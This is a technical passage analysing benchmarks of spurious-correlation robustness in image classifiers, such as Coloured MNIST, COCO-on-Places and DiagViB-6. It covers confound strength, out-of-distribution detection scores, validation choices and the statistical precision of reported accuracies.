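Hidayat describes the test as permuting the link between digits and sets of photographs, and on a poster as "same backgrounds, wrong label mapping". Neither description rules out a digit keeping its own set. On average, a random permutation of ten digits would leave one digit, or 10% of the images, with its original set. The shuffled test is therefore probably closer to random reassignment than to strict systematic shift.

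This changes the baselines. If a share *s* of the digits keep their own backgrounds, a network that reads every digit correctly has a follow rate of *s* instead of zero, and one that uses only the background has an accuracy of *s*. If we assume that the networks classified all the unswapped digits correctly, we can remove those digits from both scores by subtracting *s* and dividing by 1 − *s*:

| Share that kept their own background | One network: accuracy, follow rate | Eight networks: accuracy, follow rate |
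|---|---|---|
| As published, no correction | 71.3%, 26.9% | 88.4%, 16.3% |
| 4.7% (the minimum) | 69.9%, 23.3% | 87.8%, 12.2% |
| 10% (the average for a random permutation) | 68.1%, 18.8% | 87.1%, 7.0% |

The correction hardly changes accuracy but changes the follow rate a lot. By the published figures, the ensemble reduced following by about two fifths. If 10% of the digits kept their backgrounds, the reduction was more than three fifths, which strengthens Hidayat's conclusion. Even then, the ensemble's follow rate of 7.0% is well above the roughly 1.4% expected if its mistakes were unrelated to the background.

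Hidayat points out that a network can use the background without predicting the class that usually appears with it. A desert that usually appears with zebras might lead a network to predict "horse", which the follow rate would not count. The rate also describes only the ensemble's final answer. A fall in the rate could mean that the individual networks rely less on the background, or that averaging cancels out their background-driven mistakes.

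Studies of shape and texture often use a related score called *shape bias*. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) defines it as the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. This leaves out every answer that matches neither. A network that named the shape's class for 4% of images, the texture's class for 1% and something else for the other 95% would have a shape bias of 80%. Reporting accuracy and follow rate separately would make it obvious that the network was wrong about almost every image.

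## Tests that hold out a class or a pairing of class and background

Under both systematic and non-systematic shift, every test picture shows an object from one of the training classes. Some benchmarks deliberately leave a class, or a pairing of class and background, out of training. One design removes a whole class, such as motorcycles. The classifier then has no correct label for a motorcycle, so the test measures its confidence instead of its accuracy. Another removes only certain pairings, such as horses on sand. The classifier is still trained on pictures of horses on grass and camels on sand, and the test measures how accurately it recognises a horse on sand.

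### Ranking pictures by confidence

Ahmed and colleagues test their classifiers on the held-out zeros and motorcycles in four steps:

1. Give each held-out object a random biasing colour or background. These pictures are the anomalies.
2. Add the non-systematic test set as normal data.
3. Record the classifier's confidence in each picture, meaning the probability it assigns to its top answer.
4. Rank all the pictures from least to most confident.

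A classifier that relies on shape should be least sure of the anomalies. It should be fairly sure of a dog on a new colour, but unsure of a motorcycle even on the colour that boats had in training.

The score for the ranking is *average precision*. Go down the list and stop at each anomaly. At each stop, work out what share of the pictures so far are anomalies, then average these shares:

AP = (1/m) × (1/r₁ + 2/r₂ + … + m/r_m)

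Here m is the number of anomalies and r₁ to r_m are their positions in the list. Suppose there are five pictures, with anomalies in positions 1 and 4. The shares are 1/1 and 2/4, so the average precision is 75%. In the worst possible order, the anomalies are in positions 4 and 5. The shares are then 1/4 and 2/5, and the average precision is 32.5%, which is still well above zero.

*Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* (Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues, 2012) gives the formula for the minimum average precision. With m anomalies and n normal pictures, it is the average of i/(i + n) for i from 1 to m. The COCO tests have 100 motorcycles and 900 known objects. In the worst order, the first motorcycle is in position 901 and contributes 1/901, the last contributes 100/1,000, and the average is 5.2%. A random order scores 10.6% on average, slightly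 above the 10% share of anomalies in the test. Coloured MNIST also has about nine normal pictures for every anomaly, so its minimum and random scores are nearly the same.

### An almost perfectly wrong ranking

| Method | Coloured MNIST | COCO-on-Colours | COCO-on-Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 7.7% | 5.5% | 9.2% |
| Reweighting | 28.6% | 18.2% | 9.8% |
| GroupDRO | 35.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Conditional MMD | 78.3% | 8.8% | 9.8% |
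| PGI | 89.4% | 18.8% | 11.1% |
| PGI, true groups | – | – | 12.6% |
| *Random order* | about 10% | about 10% | about 10% |
| *Worst order* | about 5.2% | 5.2% | 5.2% |

ERM's 5.5% on COCO-on-Colours is almost the lowest score possible. The network was generally more confident about an unknown object on a familiar colour than about a known object on a new one. It would get this score if, for example, it were more confident about every motorcycle than about 95% of the known objects. If the ranking were otherwise the worst possible, having just one motorcycle as the image the network was least confident about would raise the score to 6.2%.

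A network that could not tell unknown objects from known ones would score about 10%. For a network to score 5.5%, its confidence must depend on something that separates the two sets in the wrong direction, probably how familiar the colour is.

PGI reached 89.4% on Coloured MNIST but only 11.1% on COCO-on-Places, barely better than a random order. Supplying the true groups raised the COCO-on-Places score by just 1.4 points. The gap between the datasets is probably partly because PGI recognised nearly all the digits in new colours but fewer than half of the COCO objects on new scenes. To do well on COCO-on-Places, it would have to assign higher confidence to known objects that it mostly misclassifies than to motorcycles. The low score may therefore reflect poor recognition of the known objects as much as misplaced confidence in the unknown ones.

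A method can also have higher accuracy than another but do worse when images are ranked by confidence. On COCO-on-Colours, GroupDRO scored slightly higher than PGI in the held-out class test, although its accuracy was lower under both shifts. PGI and conditional MMD had almost the same accuracy with new colours, but conditional MMD scored only 8.8% in the held-out class test, which is worse than ranking the images at random. That fits its much lower accuracy with swapped colours, since a familiar colour can make it confident about the wrong class.

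### What the score depends on

The choice of normal data has a large effect. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that their choice makes the task harder than usual, because the known objects have unfamiliar backgrounds while the unknown objects have familiar ones. A network can lose points by being too confident about unknown objects such as motorcycles or not confident enough about known objects such as dogs on new background colours, and the score doesn't separate these two errors.

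Their second ERM network for coloured digits, trained with recombined colours, shows how much this could matter. It nearly matched PGI under systematic shift, but its average precision was 46.6%, about half of PGI's. It was also less accurate than PGI with new colours, so low confidence in known digits may explain some of the difference. Giving the known and unknown objects the same backgrounds would remove this ambiguity.

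A single held-out class may also be unrepresentative. A motorcycle has wheels, as trucks and buses do, and a giraffe might have been easier or harder to tell from the training classes. *Detecting semantic anomalies* (2019), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, recommends holding out each class in turn and training a classifier on the rest. For COCO-on-Places, that would mean ten classifiers per method instead of one, not counting repeat runs. The paper also notes that many applications need to detect much subtler anomalies than a new kind of object.

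A classifier's confidence is a crude signal of whether an image belongs to a held-out class. The classifier's probabilities must add up to 1 across the classes it knows, so they indicate which known class fits best, not whether any of them fits well. An image unlike anything in training can get a high probability for a known class if it falls clearly on one side of the boundary between two classes.

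### Unknown objects and stronger confounds

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested how the strength of a confound affects *out-of-distribution detection*, the task of spotting unfamiliar inputs. They trained networks on Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto water or land scenes, and varied the share of each class that appeared on its usual scenery. The unfamiliar test pictures were either land and water scenes without a bird or pictures with neither the birds nor the scenery, such as house numbers and unrelated scenes.

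They set a threshold that accepted 95% of pictures of known birds, then counted how many unfamiliar pictures also passed. Lower numbers are better:

| Confound strength | Familiar scenery, no bird | Unrelated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.9% | 19.2% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 37.4% |
| 90% | 74.4% | 51.3% |

Ming and colleagues conclude that a stronger confound makes both unrelated pictures and empty scenes with familiar scenery harder to detect. The evidence is better for unrelated pictures, where the error rate rose with each increase in the correlation for all three collections. For familiar scenery, the rise of about 14 points is close to the standard deviation between runs, with only four runs per setting. The correlation is also only part of the problem. In the first row, at 50%, scenery does not help predict the class, yet about 60% of the empty scenes still went undetected, perhaps because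 every training picture contained similar scenery.

The networks' answers on pictures with no bird in them give more direct evidence that they rely on the background. On average, they classified 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds. Guessing between the two classes would give 50%.

Ming and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model, that a background alone can produce any level of confidence. Take two equally common classes and a picture whose object is no evidence for either. If the classifier gives the background some weight, its probability for one class is

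P = 1 / (1 + e^(−2βs))

where s is the strength of the background signal and β is a positive constant. For a confidence of 99%, 2βs has to be about 4.6, and a strong enough background will provide that. The proof also covers some classifiers whose best decision rule is the same in every training environment, which is what IRM looks for, because a combination of background features can be equally predictive in all of them. It establishes that such pictures can exist but not how common they are.

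### Replacing confidence with distance

A detector can measure how far a picture's features lie from those of the training pictures, instead of using the final probabilities. Ming and colleagues tried a standard version, Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely each class's features spread. At a confound strength of 70%, it reduced the share of unrelated pictures that passed from 47.5% with ordinary confidence to 0.8%. For empty land and water scenes, whose backgrounds were familiar from training, the share fell only from 74.7% to 69.4%.

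Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, designed SPROD, a distance method for this case. It first averages the features of each class and assigns every training picture to the nearest average. Pictures assigned to the wrong class probably share a confound with it, so SPROD puts them in separate groups within their true class. It then reassigns each picture to the nearest group in its class and recalculates the averages. A new picture's score is its distance to the closest group average. The method therefore needs no labels for the majority and minority groups.

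Zohrabi and colleagues report the probability that a detector ranks a random known picture as more familiar than a random unknown one. Guessing gives 50%.

| Unknown pictures | Confidence | Nearest training pictures | SPROD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and water scenes without birds | 62.3% | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| City and country scenes without cars | 38.5% | 91.1% | 97.4% |
| Bald men, for a hair-colour classifier | 46.0% | 54.5% | 61.6% |
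| Two held-out animal species | 79.7% | 79.7% | 82.1% |

Confidence scored below 50% in two of the rows, so the reversed ranking that Ahmed and colleagues found can occur even when the known pictures have familiar confounds. Zohrabi and colleagues attribute this to known pictures from the minority group. For example, the classifier can have low confidence on a picture of a country car in a city, while it has high confidence on a picture of an empty city street.

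The last row is the closest to a held-out class test. It comes from Animals MetaCoCo, which Zohrabi and colleagues assembled from real photographs of 26 animal classes with eight types of background. Known and held-out animals have similar backgrounds, so the normal data have no special disadvantage. Here SPROD improved on plain confidence by only 2.4 points. Its gains were much larger on pictures with no object of the relevant kind and on tasks with only two classes. When Zohrabi and colleagues kept SPROD's averages but converted the distances into class probabilities, performance also fell most on the two-class tasks.

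*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) argues that features computed from a whole image include background correlations, which can make a detector mistake unknown objects for known ones. Its method scores parts of the image separately, and the paper reports more robust detection when the method limits information leaking between regions.

### Holding out a pairing

Systematic shift already involves missing pairings. In COCO-on-Places, training includes only nine of the 81 possible pairings of nine classes and nine biasing backgrounds, so each of these backgrounds identifies a single class. Studies of held-out pairings usually show an attribute with many classes and withhold it from the others, so the classifier has evidence that the attribute doesn't identify a single class. Lake and Baroni's experiment with "jump" was a similar test for language.

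Omran and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Systematic Robustness for Scalable Visual Recognition*, argue that a classifier should not have to learn to handle a change separately for each class. If it can recognise rotated dogs and upright cats, it should also recognise rotated cats. They call this *systematic robustness* and test it by excluding some combinations of class and attribute from training. The attributes extend beyond colour and background to image corruptions, rotations and abstract depictions of objects.

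For their experiments, they adapt large collections of natural images by editing pictures automatically and controlling which ones go into training. This keeps more of the variety of real photographs than pasting objects onto flat colours. They propose a metric for systematic robustness and compare a range of models and training objectives. They cautiously conclude that corruptions, rotations and abstract depictions may be harder to handle than earlier results suggested. In *Are We Viewing the Problem of Robust Generalisation Through the Appropriate Lens?* (2022), they argue more generally for studying how models behave rather than concentrating on the statistics of training and test data.

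Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, used the same kind of design to train CLIP models from scratch. Their attribute was the style of the picture, such as photograph, painting or sketch. They divided the classes into two sets and always tested on sketches of the second set:

| Training pictures | Accuracy on the test sketches |
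|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and sketches of the first set | 19.2% |
| Photographs and other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Photographs, other styles and sketches of the first set | 28.1% |
| As above, plus sketches of the second set | 44.3% |

Training on sketches of one set of classes slightly lowered accuracy on sketches of the other set, though one would expect it to help. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the models had learned a shortcut. Removing pairings had created a new confound, because every training sketch showed a class from the first set, which made being a sketch evidence against the second.

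To check, they replaced the sketches of the first set with sketches of classes that were not possible answers in the test. Accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9% when training included the other styles, and from 19.2% to 27.1% when it didn't. The replacement sketches came from a different collection, which may account for some of the gain, but the result fits the shortcut explanation.

The effect of missing pairings was much larger for quickdraws, which are very simple doodles. A model trained on doodles of the first set, along with the other styles, recognised 50.7% of doodles from that set and 1.7% from the second. Naming the style in captions does not seem to explain the low accuracy on the second set, which was still only 0.7% when the style was removed from all captions. Kempf and colleagues found that the model processed doodles differently from other pictures in its intermediate layers,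 so what it had learned about the second set from photographs and paintings did little to help it recognise doodles.

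## How strong the confound is and what the exceptions contain

In all three of Ahmed and colleagues' benchmarks, 80% of each class's training images have that class's biasing colour or background. This percentage is the confound strength. The colours or backgrounds of the other 20% can affect a benchmark's difficulty more than the confound strength does.

### The same 80% with different exceptions

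Ahmed and colleagues trained ERM on two versions of Coloured MNIST that had the same confound strength but different exceptions. In the usual version, the exceptions had ten extra colours, and ERM got 38.7% right under systematic shift. In the recombined version, the exceptions had other digits' biasing colours, so some 7s were red, and ERM got 97.6% right under the same shift.

A simplified classifier shows why. Suppose it has a weight *w* that it adds to the score for "3" whenever the digit is red. With the usual loss function, each red training image changes *w* in proportion to

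1{y = 3} − P(3)

where P(3) is the probability the classifier gives to "3", and the first term is 1 if the digit really is a 3 and 0 otherwise. A red 3 raises *w*, a red 7 lowers it, and a digit in any other colour leaves it alone. In the usual version every red digit is a 3, so no image ever lowers *w*. A 3 in one of the extra colours may encourage the network to learn shape as well, but it does nothing to weaken the link between red and "3". Ahmed and colleagues say that the recombined exceptions provide "corrective gradients", meaning training signals that push the network away from using colour.

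Confound strength is the share of 3s that are red, which is 80% in both versions. The penalty for relying on colour depends instead on the share of red digits that are 3s. That share is 100% in the usual version and 80% in the recombined one, assuming each digit's exceptions use the other eight colours equally often.

### Which pairings the exceptions cover

A network that has seen a few red 7s might learn to ignore colour in general, or it might learn to handle only the pairings it has seen. *DiagViB-6* (Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues, 2021) introduces a benchmark that can help distinguish these possibilities. Each picture shows a textured MNIST digit on a grey background, and the experimenter controls its shape, hue, lightness, texture, size and position. The network has to name one of these attributes while another serves as the confound. Each of the two has three values, which makes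 nine pairings.

Eulig and colleagues started with complete confounding, in which each value of the label goes with one value of the confound. They then added exceptions in two ways:

- They added one, two or three of the six missing pairings and tested the network on pairings that were still missing.
- They included all six missing pairings but kept them rare, at 5%, 10% or 20% of each class's images. They then tested the network on new images of these rare pairings.

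The table gives a ResNet-18's accuracy at classifying the shape. The first column of scores averages over the five possible confounds, and the second is for whichever confound reduced accuracy the most.

| Exceptions in training | Average accuracy | Worst confound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 0% |
| One extra pairing | 51% | 2% |
| Two extra pairings | 64% | 4% |
| Three extra pairings | 76% | 28% |
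| All six, in 5% of images | 99% | 98% |

With three extra pairings, each shape appears with two of the three values of the confound. If the pairings are equally common, half of the training images are exceptions, yet the network still does much worse than one trained with 5% exceptions. The tests differ, because only the second network was trained on the pairings in its test. A few exceptions can therefore be enough if they cover every pairing in the test, but even many may not be enough if they leave some out.

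Exceptions in one class also did little to improve accuracy on another. In a further experiment, two shapes appeared equally often in two colours, while the third always had a colour of its own. Eulig and colleagues compare this to a world in which cars come in many colours but school buses are always yellow. With shape as the label, accuracy for the class without exceptions was only 2 percentage points higher than under complete confounding, averaged over the different confounds, with a standard deviation of 5. In the analogy, seeing cars in many colours would do little to help a network recognise a red bus. This fits the simplified classifier, in which only a yellow car could weaken the link between yellow and "bus".

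### A stronger confound that did less damage

With hue as the confound and 5% exceptions, the ResNet-18 in *DiagViB-6* classified 98% of shapes correctly. This 95% confound was stronger than the one in the version of Coloured MNIST where ERM got only 38.7%. The benchmarks also use different networks and numbers of digits, so it is worth checking whether colour was less informative in *DiagViB-6*.

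Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, give a formula for this. It measures how much a confound reveals about the label, in bits:

I = log₂ K + p × log₂ p + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p)/(K − 1))

Here *K* is the number of equally common classes and *p* is the confound strength. The formula assumes that the other classes' confounds appear equally often among the exceptions. The result is zero if the confound is unrelated to the label, and log₂ *K* if the confound always identifies the label.

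For three classes and a strength of 95%, colour provides about 1.25 of the 1.58 bits needed to identify the digit, or 79%. In the usual version of Coloured MNIST, the exceptions have unrelated colours, so colour identifies the digit completely in 80% of images and gives no information in the rest. It therefore provides 80% of the necessary information. Since colour was about equally informative in the two benchmarks, the most likely reason for the different results is that only one had exceptions that went against the colour rule.

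### When there are no exceptions

At a strength of 100%, every 3 is red and every red digit is a 3. Classifying by colour and classifying by shape give the same answer on every training image, so they have the same training error. Methods such as PGI have no minority group to use, and Ahmed and colleagues accept that such methods cannot work in this case. Whether the network uses colour or shape then depends on which features it tends to learn first, or on information from outside the training set.

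Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, studied the first influence. They added colours to dSprites, the collection of computer-drawn shapes, and built a training set in which colour, shape, scale and orientation each identified the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on every combination of these attributes and scored the answers four times, treating a different attribute as the correct label each time. With three classes, a network that follows only colour scores 100% when colour is the label and 33.3% for each of the other attributes. (*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, recommends the same kind of test.)

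A simple feed-forward network and a Vision Transformer both came close to this pattern. A ResNet-20 also preferred colour, though less strongly. The order of preference was much the same across ten random starting points, and when colour was unavailable, the networks relied on scale. Scimeca and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of colour rules, which have short descriptions. They argue that many more settings of a network's weights produce simple rules than complicated ones, so training is more likely to produce a simple one.

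*Right for the Right Concept* (2020) describes the usual outcome for digits. A small network trained with one colour per digit got 100% of its training images right, but only 23% of test images in which the colours no longer matched the digits.

A network trained on completely confounded data does not always rely on the confound. In *DiagViB-6*, the ResNet-18 got almost no shapes right when hue was the confound, but when texture was the confound it recognised shapes about as well as it did with no confound. Texture was the hardest of the six attributes to learn. If a benchmark had used texture as its only confound, the network would have looked robust, although nothing in the training images indicated that shape was the right feature.

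Earlier training on other data can change these preferences. Eulig and colleagues tested one ResNet-50 trained from scratch and another that kept the features it had learned on ImageNet. Under complete confounding, when position was the label, the network trained from scratch averaged 100% and the ImageNet network 68%. When hue was the label, the ImageNet network averaged 85% and the other 72%. They suggest that ImageNet contains little explicit information about object position, which makes its features less sensitive to position. Training on other data can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether that data favours the feature that defines the label.

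It is safer to collect some exceptions, which is why Ahmed and colleagues recommend sufficiently diverse sources. The earlier paper *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) also found that a network mainly used the simpler of two reliable cues, but began to use the more abstract one as well once the simpler cue was sometimes wrong.

### Changing only the strength

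Isolating the effect of strength requires varying it while keeping the same kind of exception. Park and colleagues did this by blending a texture into each CIFAR-10 photograph, using one texture for each of the ten classes. A photograph had its own class's texture with probability *p* and another class's texture otherwise, so all the exceptions were recombinations. In the test, every photograph had another class's texture, which is systematic shift.

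They trained simple classifiers on fixed features, mostly from networks pretrained on other images, and complete networks from scratch. Each cell gives accuracy, then the follow rate, which here counts answers that match the texture's class.

| Confound strength | Fixed features | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no link) | 56.9%, 4.9% | 30.5%, 6.8% |
| 25% | 55.2%, 9.9% | 24.3%, 29.0% |
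| 50% | 50.8%, 18.3% | 15.4%, 55.8% |
| 75% | 44.9%, 29.3% | 8.8%, 74.7% |
| 100% | 11.4%, 85.5% | 0.0%, 100% |

The same confound strength affected the two kinds of classifier very differently. With fixed features, accuracy declined slowly as the strength rose to 75%, then collapsed somewhere between 75% and 100%. The networks trained from scratch had already lost most of their accuracy by 75%.

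The likely reason is that these networks had difficulty learning to recognise the objects. They classified only 30.5% of images correctly even when texture was unrelated to the label. The simple classifier had a good alternative to texture because its fixed features already contained useful information about objects. This also helps to explain why recombined exceptions worked so well on Coloured MNIST but not here. These exceptions penalise a network for relying on colour or texture, but the network must also be able to learn a better rule.

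The benefit of a weak confound also disappeared quickly. When Park and colleagues continued training the 10% networks on images in which texture was a much better guide to the label, accuracy under systematic shift fell from 30.5% to 4.7% after one pass through the data. After 48 passes, the networks classified every test image by its texture. Fine-tuning a robust network on a small, heavily confounded dataset could therefore remove its robustness, at least if all of the network's weights can change.

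### When colour predicts the label better than shape

The older, two-colour Colored MNIST comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization*. Its construction, including the deliberate mislabelling, has three steps:

1. Give digits from 0 to 4 the label 0 and digits from 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. Flip each label with a probability of 25%.
3. Choose the colour that goes with the resulting label, then switch it with a probability of 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test set.

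Shape then agrees with the label 75% of the time. Colour agrees with it 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, or 85% overall if the environments are the same size. In the test set, colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

Under these conditions, the best rule for the training data is to follow colour when colour and shape point to different labels. The odds that colour is right are 85 to 15, or nearly 6 to 1, compared with 75 to 25, or 3 to 1, for shape. A classifier that used only colour would score 85% in training and 10% in the test. ERM scored 87.4% and 17.1%.

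No classifier that ignores colour can be expected to score more than 75%, because a quarter of the labels are wrong. IRM reached 66.9% on the test set, and a network given only greyscale digits reached 73.0%. IRM had an advantage over ERM because it was given the environment each image came from, so it could detect that the link between colour and label varied between environments.

Ahmed and colleagues consider the mislabelling unnecessary, since ERM fails on their own digits without it. They also argue that a more realistic model of dataset bias makes the conclusions more likely to hold elsewhere.

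The older benchmark still represents a possible situation, because real labels contain mistakes and a confound can sometimes predict the label better than shape does. ERM's reliance on colour there is the correct response to the pooled training data, whereas on Ahmed and colleagues' digits a shape rule would fit the training data better than a colour rule. Success on one benchmark may therefore not carry over to the other. IRM came within about 8 points of the ceiling on the two-colour digits but reached only 55.2% on the nine-colour ones, where it had to use inferred groups.

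### Patches, backgrounds and colour casts

The type of confound also matters when the strength and the exceptions stay the same. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, placed small pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST on CIFAR-10 photographs and added one of three confounds:

- a coloured square in the top left corner,
- a background photograph from a particular CIFAR-10 class, or
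- a colour cast, which tints the whole picture.

The training set had 20,000 images of clothing in ten classes. The confound matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of them. One test set had the same match rate as the training set, and in the other the confound was reassigned at random, which gives a match 10% of the time.

As the confound became stronger, an ordinary ResNet-18 did better on the first test and worse on the second. Its accuracy under random reassignment fell most for patches and colour casts. A Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet showed the same general pattern but was more accurate overall.

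Dembinsky and colleagues then tested the networks on pictures that contained only the clothing or only the confound, and subtracted one accuracy from the other:

Φ = A(object only) − A(confound only)

A positive value means the network does better with the object alone. For patches, the ResNet-18's value was negative at all three strengths, even at the lowest, where half of the patches were misleading. For backgrounds and colour casts, it was mostly positive at 50%, close to zero at 80%, and increasingly negative towards 95%.

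A square of fixed colour in a fixed place is about as easy to learn as a confound can be. A CIFAR-10 class contains many different photographs, and Hidayat's experiment with digits suggests that this variety makes a background harder to use. The comparison is weakened because the network never saw clothing on a plain background in training, which may lower its accuracy with the object alone. But that applies to all three confounds, so it is unlikely to explain the differences between them.

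The study's main purpose was to test ways of directing a network towards the object. The most effective was to train it on an extra copy of each picture with everything except the clothing replaced by a uniform background. Training on altered copies improved accuracy under random reassignment by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. Penalising the network when a map of its most influential pixels highlighted the background improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points, although the maps looked much better.

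The masked copies helped most with patches and strongly confounded backgrounds, and less with colour casts. Masking removes a patch or background completely, so the network has to identify the clothing some other way. A colour cast also tints the clothing itself, and that tint remains after masking. It predicts the label as well in the copy as in the original, so training on the copy does little to reduce the network's reliance on it.

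In Ahmed and colleagues' benchmarks, masking the background would remove the confound from COCO-on-Colours and COCO-on-Places, but not from Coloured MNIST, where the digit itself is coloured. Randomly changing the colours in the training images would be a more direct remedy for Coloured MNIST.

### What a benchmark should report

The most useful single item would be a table of training image counts, with a row for each class and a column for each colour or background. The rows show how strong the confound is, and the columns show whether a colour ever appears with a second class. Empty cells show which test pairings never occur in training. If the training data come from several environments with different confound strengths, as Xu and Jaakkola's do, each environment needs its own table.

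Measuring how easy each feature is to learn requires training networks, since the table does not show it. One way is to train one network on the objects alone and another on the confounds alone, then report how accurate each becomes and how long it takes. Another is to train a network with complete confounding, as Eulig and colleagues did, and test which feature it uses when the two conflict. Either measurement applies only to the network and training procedure used, so a benchmark would need to repeat it for pretrained models. The benchmark should also report how many labels are wrong, because label noise can make the confound a better predictor of the label than the object is.

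## Validation data, sample size and precision

PGI scored 51.6% under systematic shift on COCO-on-Colours, compared with 1.1% for ERM. That score depended on the strength of PGI's penalty. Ahmed and colleagues tried 17 strengths, from 0.0001 to 100,000, and three phase-in periods, and kept the combination that did best on separate validation images that included both kinds of shift. When they chose the combination using in-distribution validation images instead, PGI scored 2.8%.

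### What the validation images decide

Ahmed and colleagues repeated the choice of settings with four validation sets. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers under systematic shift on COCO-on-Colours:

| Validation images | PGI | Conditional MMD | Reweighting | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New and swapped colours | 51.6 | 27.4 | 49.1 | 43.2 |
| New colours | 38.9 | 27.4 | 39.8 | 43.2 |
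| New colours and in-distribution | 38.9 | 27.4 | 10.6 | 5.7 |
| In-distribution | 2.8 | 10.5 | 4.4 | 0.6 |

PGI leads in the first and third rows, GroupDRO in the second and conditional MMD in the last. The benchmark's ranking of methods therefore depends on how their settings are chosen.

Validating on in-distribution images tends to select a weak penalty, because most of these images have the biasing colour of their class and a model that relies on colour classifies them well. The PGI setting selected this way scored 91.9% on the in-distribution test, while the one selected on both shifts scored 78.2%. Correct group labels don't solve this problem. On COCO-on-Places, PGI with the true groups scored 42.7% when the validation set included both shifts, but 29.2%, the same as ERM, when it was in-distribution.

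Tuning on shifted images can be reasonable. Researchers comparing methods want to know what each can do, and a badly chosen penalty can make a good method look useless. Developers may also know something about the conditions in which their classifier will be used, and be able to collect a few images from them.

The case against tuning on shifted images is strongest for swapped colours. A developer who had labelled images of this kind could train on them, which was enough for ERM to cope with swapped colours on the digits. Ahmed and colleagues kept the validation images out of training for this reason, although they acknowledge that a developer would normally add them. Tuning on shifted images also favours methods with a setting that controls reliance on the confound. ERM did not have this advantage, because Ahmed and colleagues chose its settings with in-distribution accuracy in mind.

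New colours are a fair compromise. A developer can photograph objects in unfamiliar surroundings without knowing which familiar ones mislead the classifier. The choice of validation set limits what a good test score can support:

| Validation images | Claim that a good test score supports |
|---|---|
| In-distribution | The method helps a developer who has no shifted images. |
| New confounds | The method helps a developer who can collect unfamiliar confounds but doesn't know which familiar ones do harm. |
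| New and swapped confounds | The method has a setting that works, if the developer can find it. |

Ahmed and colleagues suggest that developers who know how often unusual pictures will occur could mix their validation images to match. The best setting can depend on that mix. The PGI setting selected on new colours scored 85.8% on the in-distribution test and 38.9% under systematic shift. If every picture either follows the training pattern or has swapped colours, the setting selected on both shifts makes fewer mistakes than the one selected on new colours only when more than about 37% of pictures have swapped colours.

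They conclude that a developer can improve on ERM even without swapped validation images. This is clearly true on the coloured digits, where PGI tuned on in-distribution images scored 58.2% under systematic shift, compared with 38.7% for ERM. On COCO-on-Places, the gain was only 2.7 points, from 29.2% to 31.9%, which could be due to chance.

### How much a score varies by chance

A test set is a sample of the images that the experimenters could have used. If *p* is the accuracy and *n* the number of images, the *standard error*, which is the typical size of the error from sampling, is

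SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For ERM on COCO-on-Places, *p* is 0.29 and *n* is 900, so the standard error is 1.5 percentage points. On another 900 images of the same kind, ERM would usually score within about 3 points of this result. If two methods with accuracy near 30% were tested on separate sets of 900 images, the standard error of the gap between them would be about 2.2 points, so a gap of 2.7 points would not be strong evidence of a difference.

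By this standard, gaps of less than a point are not evidence of a difference between methods. Under systematic shift on COCO-on-Places, IRM scored 28.8% and VREx 29.6%, each within half a point (four or five images out of 900) of ERM.

The published tables also give the spread over five training runs, which measures how much the result changes when the network starts from different random weights. This spread doesn't capture the error from the choice of test images, since Ahmed and colleagues describe only one set for each condition. If those images happen to be easy, all five networks will score too high and the spread will stay small. PGI scores 36.3% on COCO-on-Places with a spread of 0.4 points, but the standard error from the choice of images is about 1.6 points, four times the spread.

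Averaging the five scores reduces this error only slightly, because the networks tend to misclassify the same images. Suppose that accuracy is 29% and that, for any two runs, exactly one is correct on 20% of images. Averaging five runs then lowers the standard error from 1.5 to 1.2 points. If all the runs were correct on the same images, averaging would not lower the standard error at all.

### Comparing methods on the same images

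A more precise comparison uses the fact that both methods took the same test. For each image, calculate the share of method A's runs that got it right and subtract the share of method B's runs that did. The average of these differences is the gap in accuracy, and its standard error is

SE(gap) = s / √n

where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences. An image that both methods always get right, or always get wrong, contributes a difference of zero, so images that are easy or hard for everyone add little noise.

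In an invented example with one network per method and 900 images, A correctly classifies 60 images that B gets wrong, and B correctly classifies 40 that A gets wrong. The gap is 20 images, or 2.2 points. The paired standard error is 1.1 points, so the gap is about two standard errors. If accuracy is around 36% and we ignore the pairing, the standard error is 2.3 points and the same gap is only about one standard error.

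Pairing helps less when the gap is very small. PGI's lead over conditional MMD on COCO-on-Places was 0.4 points, or about four images. That lead would reach two standard errors only if the two methods disagreed on no more than a handful of the 900 images. Published averages don't include the per-image answers needed for this calculation, so researchers should release each network's answers along with the scores.

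### Backgrounds are a sample too

The non-systematic test in COCO-on-Places has 900 images but only three scene types, so each type appears in 300 images if they are equally common. If waterfall backgrounds disrupt a network's predictions, the network may get many of the 300 waterfall images wrong for the same reason, so the 900 results are not independent.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for samples that come in clusters, such as pupils from a few schools. It multiplies the standard error by

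√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where *m* is the number of images per scene type and ρ is the within-type correlation, which is how much more alike the results are for two images with the same type of scene than for two images from different types. With *m* = 300 and an assumed ρ of 0.01, the factor is √3.99, so the standard error doubles. For ERM, which scored 45% on this test, it rises from 1.7 to 3.3 points.

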